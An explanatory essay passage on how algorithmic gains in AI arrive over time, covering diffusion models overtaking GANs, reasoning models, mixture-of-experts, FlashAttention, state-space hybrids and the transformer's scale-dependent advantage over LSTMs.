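Diffusion models' first lead over GANs on CIFAR-10 was 3 percent, and it may not have been a lead. The GAN score used in that comparison, 3.26, comes from the first version of *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020). A later version of the paper reports a better score, 2.92, which puts the GAN ahead until November.

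The margins in Dhariwal and Nichol's paper vary more. The biggest was on ImageNet at 512 pixels, where diffusion scored 3.85 and BigGAN scored 8.43, a factor of 2.2. Without the second model, which enlarges the images, the factor is only 1.09.

GANs then retook the lead on several datasets. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) scored 2.30 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, well below any diffusion score at the time. Its method included classifier guidance, borrowed from Dhariwal and Nichol.

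*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* raises the possibility that classifier-guided models do well on FID simply because FID itself relies on an image classifier. Sauer and colleagues checked this by recalculating the scores with a randomly initialised network in place of the trained one. At 256 pixels, their GAN still ranked first, followed by Dhariwal and Nichol's model, with BigGAN far behind. So the 2021 crossover on ImageNet was probably real, even if its exact size depends on the measure.

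### Does the record line show a jump?

The jump in the CIFAR-10 record came from a better GAN, not from diffusion. The best FID for a GAN fell from 12.42 in 2019 to 3.26 in June 2020, a factor of 3.8. The new GAN's developers had found that its discriminator was memorising the training pictures, of which CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. They randomly altered every picture before it reached the discriminator, and adjusted the strength of the alterations during training. In their final results, this cut their baseline's FID from 8.32 to 5.33, and tuning the network for CIFAR-10 brought it to 2.92.

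After that, the diffusion steps look small. The record fell from 2.92 to 2.20 in November 2020. A 2021 model listed in *Score-Based Generative Modeling with Critically-Damped Langevin Diffusion* (2021) lowered it to 2.10, and the 2022 model mentioned above lowered it to 1.97. The largest step was the first, a factor of 1.33.

ImageNet at 256 pixels looks different. BigGAN's 6.95 dated from 2018, and diffusion cut it to 3.94 in one paper, which is a visible drop. But the record had stood still for over two and a half years. Spread over that wait, the drop comes to a factor of about 1.24 a year. The record then fell by another factor of 1.7 in the nine months to February 2022, so the crossover looks more like the start of a faster period than like an isolated jump. (Three or four record scores can't establish a rate, of course.)

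The crossovers were modest because part of the new method's improvement went into catching up with the established one. Suppose lower scores are better, the established method scores G, and the new method improves from D₁, which is worse than G, to D₂, which is better. The new method has improved by a factor of D₁/D₂, but the record has improved only by a factor of G/D₂, which is smaller because G is less than D₁.

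| Pictures | Diffusion's improvement at the crossover | Improvement in the record |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, June 2020 | 25.32 to 3.17, a factor of 8.0 | 1.03 |
| LSUN bedrooms, May 2021 | 4.24 to 1.90, a factor of 2.2 | 1.24 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels, May 2021 | 11.30 to 3.94, a factor of 2.9 | 1.76 |

Diffusion models improved in some huge steps on the way to overtaking GANs, but most of each one only closed the gap with GANs. The record improved smoothly because GANs were already strong. If GANs hadn't existed, the record on CIFAR-10 might well have dropped eightfold within a year.

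From 2015 to 2020, diffusion models were behind other methods at generating photographs, so those years added no gains to the record and contributed nothing to the smoothing. The gains that reached the record came between mid-2020 and 2022.

None of this measures training compute, and diffusion may not have been ahead on that measure. Sauer and colleagues estimate that Dhariwal and Nichol's 512-pixel model took 1,914 days of training on a single common graphics processor, and that their own GAN matched its FID in 400 days. They warn that the comparison is rough because part of their system was pretrained. Still, it suggests that in early 2022 the compute-equivalent gain from replacing a GAN with a diffusion model, at equal FID, could have been below 1.

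People switched to diffusion anyway, presumably for reasons that FID measures poorly. Rombach and colleagues argue that GANs did well mostly on pictures of limited variety, such as faces, and that their training doesn't scale easily to more varied data. A product that draws whatever its users type has to handle that variety.

Later fixes reduced the compute that diffusion models needed. Rombach and colleagues say that their model for generating bedroom images took a quarter of the training resources of Dhariwal and Nichol's and had half the parameters. They call its FID close, but it was worse (2.95 against 1.90, where lower is better), so the saving at equal quality must have been smaller. On ImageNet at 256 pixels, their model had a better FID than Dhariwal and Nichol's single guided model (3.60 against 4.59) with about two thirds of the parameters.

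### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The idea went from the first papers to a product in under three years, and much less of the work was public in the last stage.

In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, including the intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. The method requires no further training, but it helped mainly the largest models of the time.

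Two months later, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method that turns the same behaviour into training data. The researchers have the model write out its reasoning on many problems with known answers, keep the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and train the model on it. Then they repeat the process with the improved model.

In November 2023, news outlets reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, with a model that could solve school-level mathematics problems. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI trained it using examples of written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and makes similar ones more likely.

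The improvement looked abrupt from the outside. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, one early reasoning model reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had reached the 11th, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models, meaning how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model such as GPT-4o would have needed to match a reasoning model such as o1. They took models from a single developer, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts benchmark score from pre-training compute. They then paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it was probably built from and used the curve to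 calculate the gain.

On a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the estimate for o1 was about 9×. For Anthropic's models, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is essentially the older one with reasoning training. Those estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than their counterparts.

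The 2024 study of language models found progress of 2.7× a year. At that rate, a 10× gain equals about 2.3 years of progress. At Anson Ho's more recent best guess of 10× a year, it equals one year.

The figure combines two effects, because a reasoning model does better partly through its training and partly by writing far more before answering. Ho and Berg use the Claude models to separate the two and find that they contribute about equally on a logarithmic scale, roughly 3× each. Only the 3× from training is a saving in the ordinary sense, because longer thinking adds to the cost each time the model runs. With extended thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much.

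The gain also depends on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on competition mathematics as on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. Mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, seem to benefit most. Ho and Berg acknowledge that they had little data. They also did not correct for improvements in pre-training methods over the period, and they think this omission could make the estimate too low.

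### Are first versions usually poor?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that progress usually comes in increments for this reason. Someone invents a bad version of a new idea, which improves a little on existing methods, then someone makes a better version, and so on. Greenblatt's main example is reasoning models, where progress looks very continuous if one counts the prototype that OpenAI had in November 2023. Developers also try new ideas at small scale first, which spreads the improvement further. Greenblatt still leaves some room for a sudden breakthrough.

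Diffusion models support the claim that first versions are weak better than the claim that progress then comes in small steps. Their early versions were poor, but on photographs they were worse than the existing method, so they didn't advance the frontier at all. One change to the training loss gave a fourfold improvement, which is not much like a series of slightly better versions. The transformer fits neither claim, since it beat the established translation systems in its first paper.

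A more serious objection is that outsiders see only released models. About ten months passed between the reports about Q* and the preview of o1. If OpenAI's prototypes became ten times more efficient at a steady pace over those months, people inside the company would have seen efficiency rise by about 26 percent a month, while everyone else would have seen a single tenfold gain at the end. The November 2023 prototype is good evidence that progress was gradual inside OpenAI, but it can't explain a smooth trend in public data because it never appeared in that data.

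University researchers did much of the early work on diffusion, and they had good reason to publish even a model with an FID of 25. A company has little reason to release a reasoning model that is worse than its current product, and some reason to keep it secret. As companies do more of the important work, fewer weak first versions will become public.

The public got some of the reasoning gain in stages. Anyone could use chain-of-thought prompting from 2022, and GPT-4o could write out its steps when asked, so Ho and Berg's 10× comes on top of any gain from prompting. OpenAI also released a preview of o1 before the full version in December 2024. But Ho and Berg's method compares finished models, so it can't show how the tenfold gain built up between them. Greenblatt also accepts that companies start big training runs only occasionally, which can make progress less smooth.

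## Waiting for software and hardware: mixture-of-experts and FlashAttention

Diffusion models had to improve before they could beat the established method. Other inventions reduce arithmetic almost from the start but take years to be widely used, because existing chips and code can't run them quickly. A graphics processor (GPU) works best when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. It slows down when it has to switch between different calculations, process small batches or wait for data from another chip.

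Mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of a model for each token, has had the longest delay among today's common designs because of missing software and hardware. FlashAttention, which runs attention faster without reducing the number of operations, had a shorter delay.

### How mixture-of-experts works

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them:

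1. A small network called the router scores every expert for the token x.
2. The layer keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights g. All other experts get a weight of 0.
3. The chosen experts process the token. The others do nothing, which saves arithmetic.
4. The layer adds up the results: y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

The name "mixture-of-experts" is a little misleading, because the experts may not specialise by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) tested for this and found that Mixtral's router sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to nearly the same mix of experts.

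A mixture-of-experts model can have many parameters but use few of them at a time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as many. The real saving is much smaller, though, because a dense model could match V3 with far fewer parameters.

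### From the first idea to a trillion parameters

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the mixture-of-experts idea in 1991. Their mixture was a whole model rather than a layer inside one. Early versions also ran every expert on every input, which saved no computation, so 1991 is a poor starting date for measuring how long the efficiency gain took.

The version that saves arithmetic on a large scale dates from January 2017, when Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues published *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They explained why earlier attempts to switch parts of a network on and off had achieved little. One problem was that splitting a batch of tokens between experts leaves each expert with too few to keep a GPU busy. With 256 experts and four active per token, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert only about 16. To fix this, they pooled the tokens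 from all the GPUs in a cluster. With 32 GPUs, each expert in this example would get about 512.

Another problem was load balancing. The router tends to favour a few experts, which then learn faster, so the router favours them even more. Without correction, the busiest expert got 17.8 times the average load. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, which brought the figure below 1.5. The model's predictions also improved.

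On a standard collection of news sentences, the large mixture-of-experts model that needed the least computation slightly beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data. It used 6 percent as much arithmetic as the earlier model but about 13 percent as much GPU time, partly because the GPUs ran less efficiently.

Shazeer and colleagues had put their experts between LSTM layers. The transformer paper, which Shazeer co-wrote, came out five months later, and researchers had to fit the experts into the new design. They also needed a practical way to split such a model across thousands of chips, which at the time took a lot of hand-written code. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) automated this. A developer writes the model as if for one enormous chip and marks how to divide a few of its parts. The compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions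 for the chips, then works out the rest, including the communication between chips.

With GShard, Lepikhin and colleagues trained a translation model with 600 billion parameters in four days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips, or about 22 core-years. A dense model with 2.3 billion parameters took 235 core-years and translated less well. But sending tokens to experts and back took up 36 percent of GShard's running time with 2,048 experts per layer, up from 16 percent with 128.

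The next system, in January 2021, made the method simpler and more stable. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) sent each token to only one expert, although Shazeer's 2017 paper had conjectured that the router needed at least two to learn. Training in a fast 16-bit number format made the model fail, so the researchers used 32-bit numbers inside the router and 16-bit numbers elsewhere. This was as stable as using 32 bits throughout, and about 20 percent faster.

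Their models reached a given quality up to seven times as fast as a dense model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token. That speedup is close to the 7.2× that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer itself. The speedup was about 4× over the largest dense model they tested. One of their two biggest models was sometimes unstable, and it scored below the best dense model on a set of language-understanding tests, although it had trained on only half as much text.

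Fedus and colleagues also asked why few people were using sparse models yet. They first mentioned the "massive success" of dense models, then complexity, training difficulties and communication overhead. As long as developers could get better results by making dense models bigger, they had little reason to take on the extra engineering, so weak demand caused some of the delay.

### From research model to common design

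Mixtral, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Jiang and colleagues report that it matched or beat Meta's dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks with a fifth of the active parameters. However, serving the model, which means running it for users after training, requires keeping all 47 billion parameters in memory, because any expert may be needed next.

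Jiang and colleagues submitted changes to vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, to help others serve Mixtral. The changes added code from MegaBlocks, which efficiently handles experts with different numbers of tokens. Switch Transformer had given each expert a fixed capacity, so excess tokens skipped the expert and unused capacity wasted computation. Outsiders could download other sparse language models before Mixtral. *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading* (2023) notes that these had been available for over a year.

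DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, returned to load balancing and communication. A penalty for uneven use can make a model's predictions worse, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them best. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that counts when the router chooses experts but not when the layer combines their outputs. After every training step, the bonus falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones. (DeepSeek kept a very small penalty as a safeguard.)

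DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips exchange data while computing. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that part of each GPU handles only communication. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports that the remaining communication overhead is near zero. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments.

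Meta had kept to dense models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, until it switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4 in April 2025. In the essay *What Actually Works*, Petros Lamb, who writes a newsletter on AI design, calls this switch the clearest public sign that the method had arrived. The table compares several well-known models.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Total ÷ active |
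|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion | 17 billion | 6.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 33 |

Except for Scout, the ratio rises steadily, which suggests that developers adopted the method in stages. This would spread the gain over time, even at the frontier. But the ratio isn't a measure of efficiency, and each increase probably adds less than the one before. In Lepikhin and colleagues' 12-layer models, going from 128 to 512 experts improved the translation score by 3.3 points, while going from 512 to 2,048 improved it by only 1.3. One of Fedus and colleagues' models had already reached a similar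 ratio of about 36 in 2021, so the later rise was partly due to other developers catching up with Google's research.

By late 2026, mixture-of-experts is a normal choice for the largest models whose parameters anyone can download. Dense models are still common at smaller sizes. The companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't say exactly when the method became standard in those models.

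### FlashAttention

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip itself. To calculate attention in the ordinary way, the GPU compares every token with every other token, writes the whole grid of scores to main memory, and then reads it back to finish the calculation. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, the grid has 67 million entries, or about 134 megabytes at two bytes each. A model needs many such grids, and moving them can take longer than the arithmetic.

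FlashAttention divides the work into blocks that fit in the fast memory. The GPU loads a block, does the arithmetic, adds the result to a running total and discards the block's scores, so it never writes out the full grid. The answer is the same apart from rounding, and the arithmetic is essentially unchanged. Lamb reports that attention runs 2× to 4× faster and, on long passages, uses 10× to 20× less memory.

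Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention in May 2022. Early users had to install it separately, and at first it worked only on certain GPUs. An improved version, FlashAttention-2, followed in July 2023. Lamb dates its arrival in PyTorch, the most widely used software framework for training AI models, to January 2024. Lamb regards the method as standard from May 2024, when major models such as Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 relied on it.

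### Savings that FLOP counts miss

FlashAttention has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, but it still saves time. If attention takes 30 percent of training time and becomes three times as fast, the whole run takes 20 percent less time and costs correspondingly less.

Mixture-of-experts reduces the number of operations, but it can reduce the time by less. In one of Fedus and colleagues' tests, a sparse model reached a set quality 2.1 times as fast as a dense one on the same chips, taking 63 hours instead of 131. The dense model needed 3.4 times as many operations, based on the number of passages each model processed and the operations per passage. Better code could bring the speedup closer to 3.4×, but the compute-equivalent gain would stay the same.

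DeepSeek's work on communication is another example. If communication had taken up 36 percent of the running time, as it did with GShard's largest number of experts, the run would have needed about 4.4 million GPU-hours instead of 2.8 million for the same FLOP count.

These savings can still affect the trend indirectly. Cheaper operations let a developer with a fixed budget run more of them, which adds to the growth of training compute and realizes any gains that depend on scale. Some of the savings may also be mistakenly counted in efficiency estimates. When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, analysts may estimate it from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed rate of use. If the chips ran faster than assumed, the compute estimate is too low and the model looks more efficient than it is.

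### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long delay before deep neural networks succeeded with AlexNet. She blames it largely on general-purpose processors, which were poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks need. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, were much better at this. In 2012, a Google system used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

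Hooker thinks specialised AI chips make the problem worse for unusual ideas. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, where chips built for transformers could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

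This argument is hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody knows how a failed idea would have done on other hardware. Mixture-of-experts partly supports it. Chips built for dense multiplication made the method harder to use, but it succeeded without a new kind of chip. Lepikhin and colleagues rewrote the routing step as matrix multiplications, and MegaBlocks did something similar for the experts. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

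If an idea has to wait for suitable hardware, its gain is likely to arrive suddenly, as it did with AlexNet. Software tends to improve in smaller steps, and developers can use each one as it comes.

### Lamb's rule of thumb

Lamb proposes that the adoption lag to standard use depends mainly on how much existing infrastructure a technique forces developers to change.

| What has to change | Lamb's estimate of the lag | Example | Lamb's dates |
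|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | 12–18 months | Grouped-query attention | May 2023 to April 2024 |
| Low-level GPU code | 24–30 months | FlashAttention | May 2022 to May 2024 |
| Serving and distributed systems | 36–48 months | Mixture-of-experts | January 2021 to 2024–25 |

Grouped-query attention reduces the data a model has to keep in memory while generating text. It needs no new low-level code, so developers can include it in their next model.

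The dates for mixture-of-experts match the original papers, but the starting point is debatable. Lamb counts from Switch Transformer, which came 35 months before Mixtral, but the sparse layer was published in 2017, almost seven years before Mixtral. Lamb's choice is defensible if Switch Transformer was the first version that other developers could reasonably have copied. The lag to first use was close to zero, since Shazeer and colleagues' 2017 paper already included a model with 137 billion parameters.

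Lamb's timeline has a similar problem with FlashAttention, because official software support came sooner than it suggests. PyTorch included the original FlashAttention in version 2.0 in March 2023, ten months after the first paper. The version added in January 2024 was FlashAttention-2, which was then six months old. Two years from paper to standard use may still be about right.

The bigger weakness is that the rule has one main example for each category, so the examples can't also test it. The categories aren't firm either, since a follow-up essay, *The Hardware Friction Map*, uses mixture-of-experts as the typical case for the slowest group but scores Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in the middle one. The rule is one writer's reading of a few cases, all from before AI systems could write much of this low-level code. It is a useful rough guide to which techniques take longest, but the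 exact numbers of months deserve little weight.

Lamb says that a technique that needs new low-level code and becomes standard in under a year, for example, would prove the rule wrong. Readers can therefore check the rule against newer methods.

### State-space models and hybrids

Attention becomes expensive on long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A state-space model instead reads the text in order and keeps a memory h of fixed size. In simplified form, each token x updates the memory and produces an output y:

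hₜ = A · hₜ₋₁ + B · xₜ

yₜ = C · hₜ

A, B and C are grids of numbers, and in newer versions some of them depend on the current token. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation. An LSTM also carries a memory forward, but this simpler update lets a program combine many steps in parallel during training. Linear attention, a related method, changes the attention formula so that it too needs only a fixed-size memory.

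Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, the best-known recent state-space model, in December 2023. It needs its own low-level code, so by Lamb's rule it would become standard between December 2025 and mid-2026. But it was first used in a large model much sooner, in 2024, when the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with attention layers. Such hybrids have become more common since 2025, with examples from NVIDIA and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines linear attention, ordinary attention and mixture-of-experts.

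Models without any attention have done less well. As of December 2025, Lamb found none above 7 billion parameters and described even hybrids as niche. The later growth of hybrids suggests that Lamb was too pessimistic about them, but it doesn't contradict the rule, which allows about two years or more for a technique to become standard.

Lamb blames hardware for the limit on pure state-space models. *The Hardware Friction Map* puts their extra training cost at 1.5× for 7 billion parameters and 3× to 5× for 65 billion, but cites no measurement for either figure. The limit may also come from their fixed-size memory, which can't keep every detail of a long text, whereas attention can retrieve the exact words. If so, developers would want some attention layers on any hardware, and better chips alone wouldn't make pure state-space models competitive.

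Hybrids also let developers adopt the new method gradually, by replacing a few attention layers in one model and more in the next. The gain would then be spread out even at the frontier. However, much of the benefit is lower memory use and faster output on long texts, which a measure based on training FLOP doesn't capture.

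## Gains that grow with computing power: from attention to large language models

Hybrid models let developers adopt a new method a few layers at a time. A gain can also arrive gradually when the method doesn't change, if its advantage over the older method grows with training compute. Each larger model then benefits more from the method, even at the frontier. The best-studied case is the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The transformer's history starts in 2014, when researchers added attention to recurrent translation systems.

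### From attention to GPT-3

A typical neural translation system in 2014 used two recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. One, the encoder, read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a list of numbers. The other, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so the system translated long sentences poorly.

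Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list h_j for each source word and let the decoder draw on all of them:

1. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network scores how relevant each source position j is.
2. The system turns the scores into weights α_ij, which add up to 1.
3. It calculates the weighted sum c_i = Σ α_ij · h_j, and the decoder uses c_i to choose word i.

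This method, called attention, helped most with long sentences, and the best version translated sentences of 50 words or more as well as shorter ones. Attention raised the system's BLEU score, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. Moses, an established system built from many separate parts, scored 33.3, and the new system matched it only on sentences without rare words. The longest training run took 252 hours on one GPU, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if the chip ran at a third of its peak speed.

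The models still used recurrent networks, so training went step by step. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence in 2017, which let training run in parallel. Attention also connects any two tokens directly, which makes it easier to learn how distant words relate. It takes a lot of computation on long texts, but for typical sentences it needs less arithmetic than a recurrent layer of the same width.

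The smaller model in "Attention Is All You Need" scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation after training with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Google's recurrent system, GNMT, had scored 24.6 with seven times as much training compute.

OpenAI then trained transformers to predict general text. GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues described in May 2020, could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. Smaller models were much worse at this. Training GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

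| Date | Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Recurrent translator with attention | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| September 2016 | GNMT, English to German | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| June 2017 | Transformer, smaller model | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2017 | Transformer, larger model | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| June 2018 | GPT | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ |

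These estimates rest on different methods, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall pattern is clear enough. The smaller transformer used about twice as much compute as the 2014 system, while GPT-3 used nearly 14,000 times as much as the larger transformer. Parallel training made that increase practical. GPT-3 processed passages of 2,048 tokens, which an LSTM would have had to process one token at a time.

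### Recurrent parts in Google Translate

Google researchers invented the transformer, but Google Translate was slow to drop recurrence. It adopted GNMT, a recurrent system, in 2016. In 2020, three years after the transformer paper, Google Research's *Recent Advances in Google Translate* announced a replacement with a transformer encoder and a decoder that was still recurrent (Synced, 2020). Together with other changes from the previous year, the new design raised quality by an average of 5 BLEU points across more than 100 languages.

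*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes a standard set of tests for comparing AI training systems. The tests included both a transformer and GNMT, a recurrent network. GNMT was less accurate, but the benchmark's designers wanted to represent the many applications that used recurrent networks.

A recurrent decoder takes little computing power to run because its memory has a fixed size. Well-tuned recurrent models could also compete with the transformer in translation. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) presents RNMT+, an improved recurrent translator that scored slightly higher than the larger version of the transformer and needed fewer operations to process a sentence. At the scale of translation models, developers had no urgent reason to switch completely to transformers.

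### How one invention produces a yearly gain

*Excess loss* is the part of the loss above the floor that no model can get below. Suppose the old method's excess loss is A · C^(−a) at compute C, and the new method's is B · C^(−b), with b greater than a. The new method's loss then falls faster as compute grows. The gain follows in three steps:

1. With compute C, the old method reaches an excess loss of A · C^(−a).
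2. The new method reaches the same loss with compute C_new, where B · C_new^(−b) = A · C^(−a). Solving for C_new gives C_new = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b).
3. The compute-equivalent gain is f(C) = C / C_new = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b).

Because b is greater than a, the exponent 1 − a/b is positive and the gain rises with compute. If a and b were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

Here C is the compute the old method would have needed. Developers who have already switched know only the compute they used, C_new. In terms of C_new, the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) · C_new^(b/a−1). If they multiply their compute by k every year, the gain is multiplied by k^(b/a−1) each year.

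Even a small difference in exponents can make the gain grow substantially over time. With a = 0.05, b = 0.06 and compute growing 5× a year, the gain grows by a factor of 5^0.2, or 1.38, each year. After ten years it is 25 times as large, without any further invention. On a logarithmic chart, the gain follows a straight line only as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate.

### Small improvements add up to little

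Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. (Gundlach and colleagues first published their study in November 2025; the figures here come from the revised version.) They began with ablations, in which researchers swap one part of a model for an older or different one and retrain the model. Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

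| Change | What it affects | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the model represents the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function applied inside the feed-forward network | 1.17× |
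| Different learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05× |

Even these gains overlap, so testing them one at a time can exaggerate what each contributed. The researchers built a "Retro" transformer by undoing four of the later improvements together: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The separate results implied that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare undoing a single improvement to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T.

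### LSTMs and transformers at different scales

Next, the researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same web text. For each design, they searched for good learning rates at several sizes, then fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, assuming that loss could not fall below 1.9.

| Design | Exponent | Coefficient |
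|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements between them provide roughly the same gain at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

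The curves give a gain of about 77× when extended to 2017 levels of compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended them further to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, where they attribute a 352× gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. This estimate assumes that developers still divided compute between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020, a recommendation that turned out to be wrong.

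### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following their formula would make the model 29 times as large and the training text only 3.5 times as long.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow about equally, by a factor of ten each in this example. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher using about the same compute. Later work traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to their small models, their way of counting parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

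The value of the correction depends on scale, even though it changes no part of the model. A formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the published scaling laws gives a saving of about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The size of this saving depends heavily on how developers actually trained their models, as GPT-3 shows. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is 20. According to the same scaling law, a better balance between parameters and training data would have reached GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. If OpenAI had followed Kaplan and colleagues' formula exactly, GPT-3 would have had about 500 billion parameters, and the possible saving would have been elevenfold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many developers used.

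### How much of the total arrived gradually

Putting the parts together gives a total of 3,360× at 2023 compute, relative to an LSTM.

| Source | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. "Everything else" includes 2× for mixture-of-experts, which comes from other papers. The total averages 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023 and is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress might have been as little as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives for hardware over ten years.

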